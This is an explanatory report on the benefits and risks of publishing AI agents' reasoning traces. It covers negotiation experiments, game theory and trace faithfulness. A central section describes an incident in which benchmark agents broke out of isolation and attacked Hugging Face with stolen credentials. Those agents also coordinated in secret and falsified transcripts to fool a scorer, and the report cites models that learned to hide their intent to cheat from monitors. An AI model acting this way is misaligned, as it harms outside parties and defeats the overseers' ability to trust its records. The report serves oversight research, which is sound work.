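# Publishing the Reasoning of Interacting AI Agents: Benefits and Risks

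## What is disclosed when agents' reasoning is made public, and to whom?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Other software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a chat channel. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether they cooperate, compete or do some of both. As they run, the agents leave records of how they came to act as they did. Publishing these records lets outsiders check what the agents did and why, but it also lets rivals, fraudsters and other agents read them.

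A language model often writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The transcript is the full record of a run: the agent's instructions, its reasoning trace, the messages it sent and received, and its tool calls and their results. From a transcript, an analyst can draw a reasoning graph, a diagram of which beliefs, messages and steps led to which decisions, within one agent or across several. The decision rule is the policy or program that maps whatever an agent observes to what it does, so it covers every run, including future ones.

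### A bicycle sale

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a second-hand market for 69 of its employees in which Claude agents did all the buying and selling. Each agent had instructions based on an interview with its owner. The agents haggled in shared channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, and no human approved the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) includes the messages from one sale. An agent advertised for a bike of any kind and told the whole channel that it could spend up to $100, which a careful haggler would have kept private. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for $75. The buyer's agent mentioned the tires and the latch and offered $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and they agreed on that price.

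Anthropic's account includes the agents' messages but not the reasoning behind them. To show what else could be published, this example keeps the account's three prices and invents the rest. The buyer's owner has privately set a limit of $80, and the seller's owner will take no less than $45. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both owners better off than no sale, so the agents are bargaining over how to divide the $35 difference. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports experiments on bargaining agents with this structure. Its reference point is the Nash bargaining solution, the price that splits the difference evenly, which here would be $62.50. At $65, the buyer gains $15 and the seller gains $20.

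The buying agent's reasoning graph begins with two inputs, its $80 limit and the seller's advertisement. One arrow runs from the advertisement's mention of repairs to a lower estimate of the bike's value, and another runs from its mention that the price is negotiable to a guess at the seller's limit, perhaps $50. The agent then considers what the seller expects it to pay. The buyer's own advertisement sounded desperate, so the seller probably expects something close to $75. The agent therefore plans to say it has little money and start with a low offer, and it sends a message offering $55. When the seller counters with $65, the agent compares that with its $80 limit in the last step and accepts.

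The selling agent's graph begins with its $45 limit and the buyer's eager advertisement, which suggest that the buyer would pay about $80. The buyer's low offer and hard-luck story reduce that estimate to about $70. The agent then considers what the buyer thinks it will accept, and the opening offer of $55 suggests a guess of about $50. So $65 looks profitable and likely to succeed.

The two graphs join at the messages. The buyer's hard-luck story is an output of one and an input of the other, and if the joined diagram is right, the story saved the buyer's owner some money, because without it the seller might have held out for $75. Nobody could work that out from the prices. (Words like "guess" and "think" are shorthand here for estimates that appear in an agent's text and affect what it does next.)

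Real agents do go through steps of this kind, sometimes on instruction. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the buyer is instructed to infer the other side's hidden type from its prices and language, and not to reveal its own limit or hidden reasoning in a message. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) charts a causal chain of reasoning for a single round of a repeated game. It also tracks how accurately a model identified its opponent's strategy, and how likely it was to choose the best action, as its reasoning progressed. Both measures rose against an opponent that always cooperated, one that moved at random, and one that cooperated until the first betrayal and never again. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, a reading taken before any reasoning did better, so a reasoning graph can show an agent moving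 away from the right answer.

### What, to whom and when

Suppose someone wants to publish the bicycle sale. At minimum, they would release the actions: $75, $55, $65, deal. Even from these, readers can infer that the seller's limit is $65 or lower and the buyer's is $65 or higher, if both agents obeyed their instructions.

Messages add the reasons the agents gave each other, which may be false. The reasoning trace adds the private limits, the guesses about the other side and the plan. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a sample turn that shows how far apart the two can be. The agents in their system produce hidden reasoning, a spoken line and a formal bid at every turn, and the software strips out the reasoning before the opponent sees the rest. In the sample, the buyer's reasoning notes a budget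 of $50 and a plan to counter with $35 "to extract more surplus". The spoken line is that it "can only do $35". A reader of the messages sees a buyer at its limit, and a reader of the trace sees $15 of room. (Whether a trace reflects what in fact produced the decision is a separate problem.)

The decision rule reveals more than any single trace. Suppose the bicycle buyer's rule is to offer $20 below the asking price, then agree to split the difference if the result is within the owner's limit. With an asking price of $75, the agent offers $55 and settles at $65, as in the real sale. A seller who has read the rule, including the limit, asks $90. The agent offers $70 and agrees to split the difference at $80, the most the owner was willing to pay.

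For an agent built on a language model, nobody can write the rule down in a sentence. It consists of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the instructions and the surrounding software. Publishing the weights alone would not reveal the $80, which is in the instructions, but it would let anyone rehearse against a copy of the agent as often as they liked. Access can also be weaker. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that an agent may be able to question another without seeing its weights, or may know only that both come from the same model family.

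The possible readers of an agent's reasoning are the operator who runs the agent, auditors, researchers, the public, and other agents. The existing literature mostly considers human readers. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey of the field, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) list end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties. They argue that one execution record can supply a different view for each, with selective disclosure where privacy or security requires it. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who build and use multi-agent systems at one large technology company, and sorted their needs into those of developers, users and governance. One developer wanted to know at every moment what an agent knew when it made a decision. Another thought users were better served by a plain account of how the system works,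 with its pros and cons. Neither paper includes other agents among the readers it lists.

It is hard to keep other agents from reading published reasoning, because an agent with a web browser can read any page that the public can. An agent selling someone a bicycle, for example, may look up how that buyer's last purchase went. Published transcripts may also help to shape future agents, since developers train new models on text from the internet. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that varying how much of the training text depicted AI systems behaving well or badly changed how the finished models behaved. Some of that text was synthetic documents written for the study, so it is an inference, though a fairly natural one, that real transcripts would have a similar effect.

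The effect of a disclosure depends on its timing. If the buyer's rule is public before the sale, the seller can prepare for it, but the buyer can also use it to make a credible promise. During the sale, a leaked trace reveals the buyer's limit while the seller can still use it. Afterwards, knowing the $80 limit is useless for this bicycle, but the habit of splitting the difference will carry over to later sales. Raza and colleagues similarly distinguish between design, operation and outcome. In practice, the outcome stage tends to get the most attention. One builder whom Naik and colleagues interviewed said that developers usually start to think about transparency "when things don't go as expected".

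Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five language models in negotiations, with 80 trials for each arrangement of who knew what. Contrary to what one might expect, when only one agent knew both sides' limits, that agent got the worse deal, whether it was the buyer or the seller. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the uninformed buyer took about 70% of the available gain. The uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, while the informed ones opened with softer demands and conceded more. It would be rash to rely on this result, because nobody had trained these five models to bargain and the goods were things like rice and soap. When the same researchers trained a small model for profit, it struck better deals and became less honest.

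### Two games

Agents haggling over a price are disputing how to divide a gain, but agents also face situations in which each is tempted to cheat. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of these situations called the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two arrested robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

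The bicycle version starts after the handshake. Each agent must now send its half of the bargain without seeing what the other has sent. The seller can ship the bike as described or ship a wreck, and the buyer can send good money or a payment that will bounce. Honest dealing counts as cooperating and cheating as defecting. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use, and the seller's number first, the game looks like this:

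| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Seller cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Seller defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer pays, the seller gets 3 by cheating and 2 by being honest. If the buyer cheats, the seller gets 0 by cheating and −1 by being honest. The seller does better by cheating either way, and so does the buyer, so both cheat and get 0 when each could have had 2. Mutual cheating is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

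The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Five selling agents each have $10 and can put it towards a shared service that screens out fraudulent buyers. The service is worth three times what it costs, and everyone benefits equally. If all five pay in full, each ends up with $30, compared with $10 if none does. But each dollar an agent pays earns it only 60 cents back. A lone holdout keeps its $10 and gets $24 from the others' contributions, for a total of $34, so each agent has an incentive to pay nothing. Games like these two, where each party gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if everyone cooperated, are called social dilemmas.

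In both, the players choose without seeing how the others decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses what happens without that assumption, and credits the philosopher David Gauthier with the idea of a transparent player, whose intentions are completely visible to others. No human is fully transparent, but people often predict one another correctly, which suggests that they are at least "translucent". Software can come much closer to full transparency. If the buyer's agent could read the seller's decision rule and verify that it ships a sound bike to honest payers and a wreck to everyone else, cheating would no longer be profitable. Game theorists call a set of programs that can read one another a program equilibrium if no player gains by switching to a different program.

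### Reasons for and against

Supporters of publication argue that it lets other researchers study how agents reason about one another and repeat the work. They also argue that it supports accountability. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel with different models, and when a weaker model represented the seller, the same bike went to the same buyer for $38. Participants did not notice such gaps and rated the weaker and stronger models' deals as almost equally fair. Anthropic found the difference only because it could compare the records of all the runs. Supporters add that a trace may reveal a plan to deceive before it does any damage, and that published reasoning could help agents cooperate in the way that readable decision rules allow.

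However, others can exploit a published rule or limit, as the seller who asks $90 does. Transcripts can leak what owners told their agents in confidence. Competitors can train their own models on published reasoning to copy the abilities of the model that produced it, a practice called distillation, which gives developers a commercial motive to withhold traces. Agents can also collude, meaning they cooperate in ways that serve themselves and harm the people or rules they are meant to serve. Two selling agents that can read each other's rules might use them to keep bicycle prices up. Duclaux and colleagues consider a more worrying case, in which developers set agents to check on one another and the agents cover for each other instead. They model this as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same outcome that looks attractive between an honest buyer and an honest seller.

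## What do outsiders learn from the reasoning of interacting agents?

The most detailed evidence of what outsiders can learn from disclosed reasoning comes from an incident that nobody planned to study. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

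OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with their raw reasoning traces. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

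### Why the agents attacked

Suppose an outsider saw only that the agents broke into a company that stores datasets from hacking tests and downloaded private ones. The outsider would naturally guess that the agents wanted the answers to the tests.

The traces point to a different main motive, which was to learn how the agents would be scored and how to fool the scorer. (A motive here is a reason that appears in an agent's text before it acts.) An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve through the specified weakness, and the agents that went looking for help had usually been given one of these. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got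 its flag the wrong way. Some hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would give them clues about the scorer.

OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts. Any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. Hundreds of agents spent days acting on a false belief from a public document. Without their reasoning or messages, it would look bizarre that they had a winning answer but attacked another company instead of submitting it.

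To estimate how common each motive was, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour. The model tagged information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason for 97 of them, task solutions or records of other runs for 89, shared infrastructure or login credentials for 66, and helping other agents for 21. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and they point out that the two leading motives are hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another run's records for either reason. The ranking is probably right, but the exact figures may not be reliable.

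A developer that thought its agents were trying to get the answers would restrict access to them, which would have done little here. Removing the impossible tasks and telling the agents how the scoring worked might have helped more.

### Peers, duplicates and sacrifices

Helping others was a minor reason for joining the attack, but it was much more prominent in the rest of the agents' work. They posted discoveries that could not help with their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of the free-riding that a public goods game rewards. Newcomers tended to take whatever work was available, often without considering whether it would benefit them. In their traces, they call the other agents "peers" and the group a "collective". One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain some of this behavior,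 but the investigation did not cover training.

Nearly all the agents ran on one model, so those that had been given the same task were almost identical, and they noticed this. The agent that founded the message board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, introduced itself as an exact duplicate, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned in its trace that the newcomer had enough budget to take over the research, and it sent the notes. In its own trace, the newcomer called the founder its predecessor and crossed off an inspection that someone had already done.

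This newcomer became one of the board's main coordinators. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate instead of owning everything, and it sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

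The agents also developed rules for shared work, such as announcing a plan and waiting for vetoes. In one team, only one member was supposed to write to a certain file. The file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate with a spare copy considered whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing, looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. Elsewhere, an agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to object, heard nothing, and went ahead.

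In the strangest material, agents accepted losses for the group. Some experiments were likely to crash an agent's run or make it fail its task, so coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was lost anyway and that the result would help hundreds. The reluctant agent's trace includes an "emotional check", in which it reported a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget. It then decided that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, and it seems to have done so.

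By their own reckoning, the agents sacrificed less than it sounds. An agent that had seen its calculated flag described itself as "poisoned", because the imagined scorer would find the flag in its transcript and fail it. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early because it thought its own prospects were probably near zero already. But that reasoning depended on the same mistake about the scorer, since a poisoned agent knew its flag and could have passed by submitting it. At least one agent also put its own task ahead of the group. It had proposed a way to get information about the scorer back to the board and set up the experiment in its own run, but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high for what the others would learn.

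The traces also show that many agents recognised the attack as outside the scope of their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Another refused to take part. A third held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. The researchers had a model search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, and it found between three and six, none of which did so. An action log would also show that no agent alerted a human, but it takes the reasoning to see that nearly all of these agents apparently never considered it.

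### Would messages or summaries have been enough?

Much of this was on the message board, where agents sent assignments, vetoes and appeals to keep a promise. One of the founder's messages there describes the scorer as strict about how an agent got its flag. Reading the board alone would have been enough to show the delegation and probably the false belief. The reluctance, the private calculations about risk and the passing thoughts about telling someone come from the traces.

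The messages were also very hard for people to read. They were clipped strings of capitals and abbreviations, which other agents often seemed to understand at once, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The investigators at first thought one recurring word referred to a phase of some joint project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had a much fuller set of transcripts and could match messages to senders.

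The investigators also needed more than a selection of the most incriminating transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered in the fuller set that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

Summaries had worse problems. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far too much for three people to read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and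 the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Only people with access to the transcripts can catch an error like that. Readers of the published report have only excerpts and paraphrases, so they have to take figures like the 97 out of 100 on trust.

Still, the investigators say they could not have done the job in the time they had without AI help. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. If OpenAI had just posted all the transcripts online, few outsiders could have afforded to read them this way.

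### Fairness in two economic games

An incident on this scale is messy, and nobody can rerun it. Games with known payoffs make it easier to compare what agents do with what they write. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play two such games over several rounds. Each copy ran in its own session and could not see the others' reasoning.

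In the resource game, agents bid for shares of a resource such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share proportional to it. If two agents both value the whole resource at 2, the Nash equilibrium is for each to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the resource, worth 1, and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9, so the game is a social dilemma.

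In one run, agent 1 cut its bid to 0.1 and agent 2 cut its to 0.2. Agent 1 got a third of the resource and a profit of 0.57. If it expected agent 2 to bid 0.2 again, its most profitable next bid was about 0.43, which would have earned it 0.94. Instead it stayed at 0.1, explaining that it was already doing better than at the start, and that keeping its bid there would invite agent 2 to come down to 0.1 as well and "equalize our profits".

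In the other game, named after the economist Cournot, firms choose how much to produce, and each unit earns less as total output rises. With two agents, each unit earns 15 minus total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent produces 5 units and makes a profit of 25. If each produced 3.75, both would make about 28. The agents started at 5. Agent 1 cut its output to 4 and then lower, agent 2 followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75.

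Yao and colleagues model an agent in this game as maximising the following, where x₁ is its own output and x₂ the other's:

own profit + θ × (other's profit) − (γ/2) × (x₁ − x₂)²

The weight θ measures concern for the other agent's profit, and γ measures dislike of unequal outputs. An agent that maximises this sum chooses x₁ so that

15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ − γ(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

When agent 1 produced 4 and agent 2 produced 5, this becomes 2 − 5θ + γ = 0. Yao and colleagues give θ as 0.4, which assumes that γ is zero, but θ = 0.6 with γ = 1 fits equally well. The outputs give one equation for two unknowns, so a log of actions cannot by itself distinguish an agent that cares about the other's profit from one that also dislikes unequal shares. The agents' explanations could show which kind of agent it is, if they are accurate. Yao and colleagues say they used the agents' step-by-step reasoning, as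 well as their moves, to derive rules for how the two weights change.

The same issue arose when they tested a betrayal. They made agent 2 raise its output to 5.625 units in the sixth round, and agent 1 responded with 5, somewhat more than the 4.69 that would have earned it the most. They read this as punishment, with θ falling to zero and γ rising to 1. When agent 2 then cut its output to 2.5, agent 1 returned to 3.75. The reasoning also included details that would be hard to infer from the moves. An agent that did not know how much the other valued the good assumed that the other's valuation matched its own. Agents also reasoned backwards from the last round and became less cooperative as it approached.

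Yao and colleagues conclude that fairness is central to how the agents reason, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In the resource game, the researchers told the agents in the prompt that they would all gain by lowering their bids together, and suggested signalling an intent to cooperate and punishing anyone who took advantage. When they asked an agent only to maximise its profit in the current round, play settled at the Nash equilibrium. The researchers also say they obtained the reasoning by asking the agents about it, so it may be a justification written after the fact. The passage they quote is mostly about profit and mentions equal shares only once, as an inducement to the other agent.

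Readers can raise that last doubt only because the paper prints the passage. From the summary alone, they would have had to accept the word "fairness". Some of the better evidence for fairness comes from behaviour. In games with more than two agents, cooperation broke down when each agent could see only the total of everyone's actions. That total is enough for an agent to work out its own payoff, so perhaps cooperation broke down because the agents couldn't compare themselves with one another.

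### Working out which agent failed

Much of the research on published transcripts concerns ordinary failures, such as a team of agents writing a broken program or getting a sum wrong. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 runs from seven systems, which failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts first read 150 transcripts, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and spent more than 20 hours apiece on them. They then listed 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators independently applied the list to 15 transcripts and reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model labelled the full collection. For each run, the public dataset, *MAD*, includes the system, the model, the task, the full trace and whether each kind of failure occurred.

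An action log cannot show some of these failures. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action made up 13.2% of the failures, and finding one requires a record of both. Other failures appear in the log, but their cause is ambiguous. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required username format but did not tell the supervising agent, which did not ask for it and repeatedly failed to log in. An action log would show the failed logins, but Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information of this sort can mean that one agent withheld it, that another ignored it, or that the system lost track of the conversation, and each would need a different repair.

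Reading the transcripts also led to improvements. In ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, a subordinate sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive agent's agreement. With the underlying model unchanged, giving the chief executive the last word raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check of the finished program against the task's overall aim raised it by 15.6%.

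Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, examined 184 failures from 127 systems to identify which agent was responsible and at which step. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts needed about 84 hours in total to label the set, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels. The best automated method for naming the agent was right only 53.5% of the time, and the best one for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

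Those figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer methods do better. The figures still show that reading more of the log helps identify the agent at fault, but a longer log makes the faulty step harder to find. Given the whole log at once, GPT-4o named the right agent a little over half the time, compared with 25% to 35% when it read step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found. But with the whole log, it did worse than random guessing at finding the faulty step in the shorter runs, and in the longest runs every method scored close to zero on this task.

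Because Zhang and colleagues released their data, others could try to do better on the same failures. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one model turns the transcript into a graph of what influenced what, much like a reasoning graph, and another explores the graph and checks its claims against the log. On the data from automatically generated systems, this raised accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure from 46.4% to 55.2%, with the same underlying model. Structured logs also did better than raw transcripts. This is a point in favour of publishing some kind of digest, though the best method still needed the log to check it.

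Other work tests how much of the record an investigator needs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) compares diagnosis from complete traces with diagnosis from reduced ones. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which examines the same problem, complete traces improved results by up to 76.5% over traces with only the agents' outputs. The reduced traces mostly omit what each agent had been told. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) similarly attributes the difficulty of diagnosis to logs that record surface exchanges but not where information came from, and proposes building this source information into the text as the agents generate it.

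It is less clear how far lessons from one system's transcripts apply to another. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that the categories for diagnosing a system must come from that system's own traces, because no other source reflects its tools, roles and subject matter. If so, a public collection is of limited use to people with different systems. But the 14 categories of Cemri and colleagues remained a strong baseline in that paper's experiments, so they seem to transfer fairly well.

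*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that outsiders can manage with less information. It studies 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answer a question, see one another's answers and revise their own. It also examines 500 debates that ended in the right answer, 91.2% of which contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but the groups differed in what happened next. Agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. They agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones.

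Pitre and colleagues then built an early-warning system for problems such as premature agreement. It uses only the agents' answers, how these change from round to round and the agents' stated confidence, not the text of their messages. They report that it missed few cases, but this doesn't show how many false alarms it raised. A developer could run a monitor like this without keeping any reasoning. To train it, however, Pitre and colleagues needed 304 debates labeled with the round in which each error began, and those labels came from the full record.

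## Can a published reasoning trace be believed?

The conclusion that the Hugging Face agents mainly wanted to fool a scorer rests largely on reasons they wrote down. A written reason explains an action only if it helped produce that action. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced a decision.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks faithfulness into three testable conditions. In a faithful run, information flows from the prompt to the answer through the trace. The trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. In an unfaithful run, the model reaches the answer without using the trace, even though the trace may look plausible.

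Suppose the bicycle buyer accepts $65, and the only reason in its trace is that the price was under its $80 limit. The seller had also mentioned that someone else was coming to see the bike at six. A researcher can rerun the sale without that remark. If the agent now holds out for $60, the remark affected the price, and the trace is incomplete because it leaves the remark out.

### Planting a cue

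The standard test works the same way, but with exam questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered every question once without a cue and then again with various cues that pointed to a wrong answer. The cues included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, a statement of what the automatic grader expected, and an answer key obtained without authorization. If the model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the cue.

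With these five cues, the models switched answers 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it. Some answers probably changed by chance rather than because of the cue, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

These numbers depend heavily on how the test is run. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. He suggests the gap arose because his cues were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed since the earlier study. He also tried a second scoring method, which passed any trace containing a telltale phrase and sent the rest to a panel of three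 models. For the professor cue, this method gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. A trace that mentions the professor and then presents the answer as the model's own work would pass the phrase test but could fail the stricter one.

For interacting agents, the differences between cues matter more than the average. The rate of acknowledgment in the traces was 79.4% for the unauthorized answer key but only 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer. Agents often influence one another by claiming expertise or by pointing to something the other agent said before, and these tactics resemble the two cues with the lowest rates. Exam results may not carry over to negotiations, but these suggest that traces may often fail to show how one agent persuaded another.

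An incomplete trace can still affect the answer, at least on some tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted text into models' reasoning to steer them away from something they otherwise included in over 99% of responses. Two Qwen models then included it less than 15% of the time. The effect on DeepSeek-R1 was smaller. It included the same thing in about 26% of cases when the inserted text was extreme and 44% when it was plausible.

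### Unspoken reasoning in a repeated game

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* applies more direct tests to an agent playing against another player. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model played 250 30-round games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of fixed opponent. In every round, the researchers cut the trace off after each sentence and asked the model, in two multiple-choice questions, what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They used the probabilities the model gave to the options to track its belief about the opponent and its intended action.

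In the fourteenth round of one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model spent ten sentences repeating the instructions. It then wrote that the opponent had been cooperating consistently, and the probability it gave to the right opponent began to rise. Once this belief settled, about halfway through the trace, the model needed as few as five more sentences to switch to defecting. Deleting the sentence about the opponent's record changed what the model predicted in later sentences.

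Across all the games, changes in belief tended to come before changes in intended action. The model's belief about an always-defecting opponent typically settled 29% of the way through the trace, and its belief about a tit-for-tat opponent settled 88% of the way through. Its intended action usually settled only at 98%. If the model had chosen its action first and written the reasons afterwards, the intended action should have settled much earlier.

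The researchers then searched the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each word, for ideas missing from the trace. Their method translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce. In 73.9% of rounds, words such as "exploit" and "exploited" appeared in the activations but never in the trace. The figure was 70.6% for words about punishment and retaliation, 96.9% for a group containing "sucker", "vulnerable", "naive" and "selfish", and 2.4% for words about reciprocity. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the activations 605 tokens before the model wrote that its opponent might be trying to exploit it.

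The researchers interpret this as unspoken fear of exploitation or punishment. That may be right for some rounds, but the exploitation words were more common against an opponent that always cooperated than against one that always defected. An opponent that always cooperates is not exploiting anyone, so the activations in those games may have more to do with the model taking advantage of its opponent. Because the researchers matched particular words, a trace that said "take advantage of me" would also be counted as not mentioning exploitation. They also did not test whether removing these ideas from the activations changed the model's choices. The experiment is good evidence that the trace omits things the model represents internally, but much weaker evidence about how those things affected its choices.

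A reader of published transcripts could not repeat this check without access to the model's weights. In the Hugging Face case, even the outside investigators could not query the main model.

### Gaps and forgeries in the Hugging Face record

Even a faithful trace can be part of an unreliable transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained falsified records of tool use, and they identified at least 96 of these transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot, and they saw no sign that agents had used the technique to hide anything larger. However, their automated search missed several cases they knew about, and more careful forgeries would be harder to find.

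In every case the investigators saw where an agent wrote about altering its transcript, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One explanation the investigators offer is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning traces, so the agents may never have learned to account for who reads them. An investigator would normally check the reasoning against the log of actions, but here the agents had tampered with some of the logs and apparently left the reasoning alone.

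Any agent could post to the message board under any name. One admitted to accidentally impersonating another and setting off a response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429 out of tens of thousands, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Anyone using a published message log to reconstruct who persuaded whom would need to allow for misattributed messages.

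Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board during the main period, which is probably enough to show broadly what happened.

The investigators' dependence on AI analysts is a bigger concern. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no instance of it misleading them on purpose, but they could not rule this out. Findings about rare events are the most vulnerable to such errors. For example, if a search missed some thoughts of alerting a human, such thoughts would look rarer than they were.

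OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty reasoning excerpts word for word, citing intellectual property, so they had to paraphrase other excerpts. They mark the paraphrases clearly, but each one includes an interpretation of very cryptic text.

### Training the reasoning to look good

If published reasoning embarrasses a developer or alarms its customers, the developer has a reason to train the model until its reasoning looks better. That training can make the reasoning less informative.

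In 2025, OpenAI described a monitor that read the reasoning and actions of coding agents and was very good at catching attempts to cheat on software tests. But when models were penalised enough for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, they learned to hide their intent and kept cheating, a result the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The developer then has cleaner traces but can no longer rely on them for warning of the cheating.

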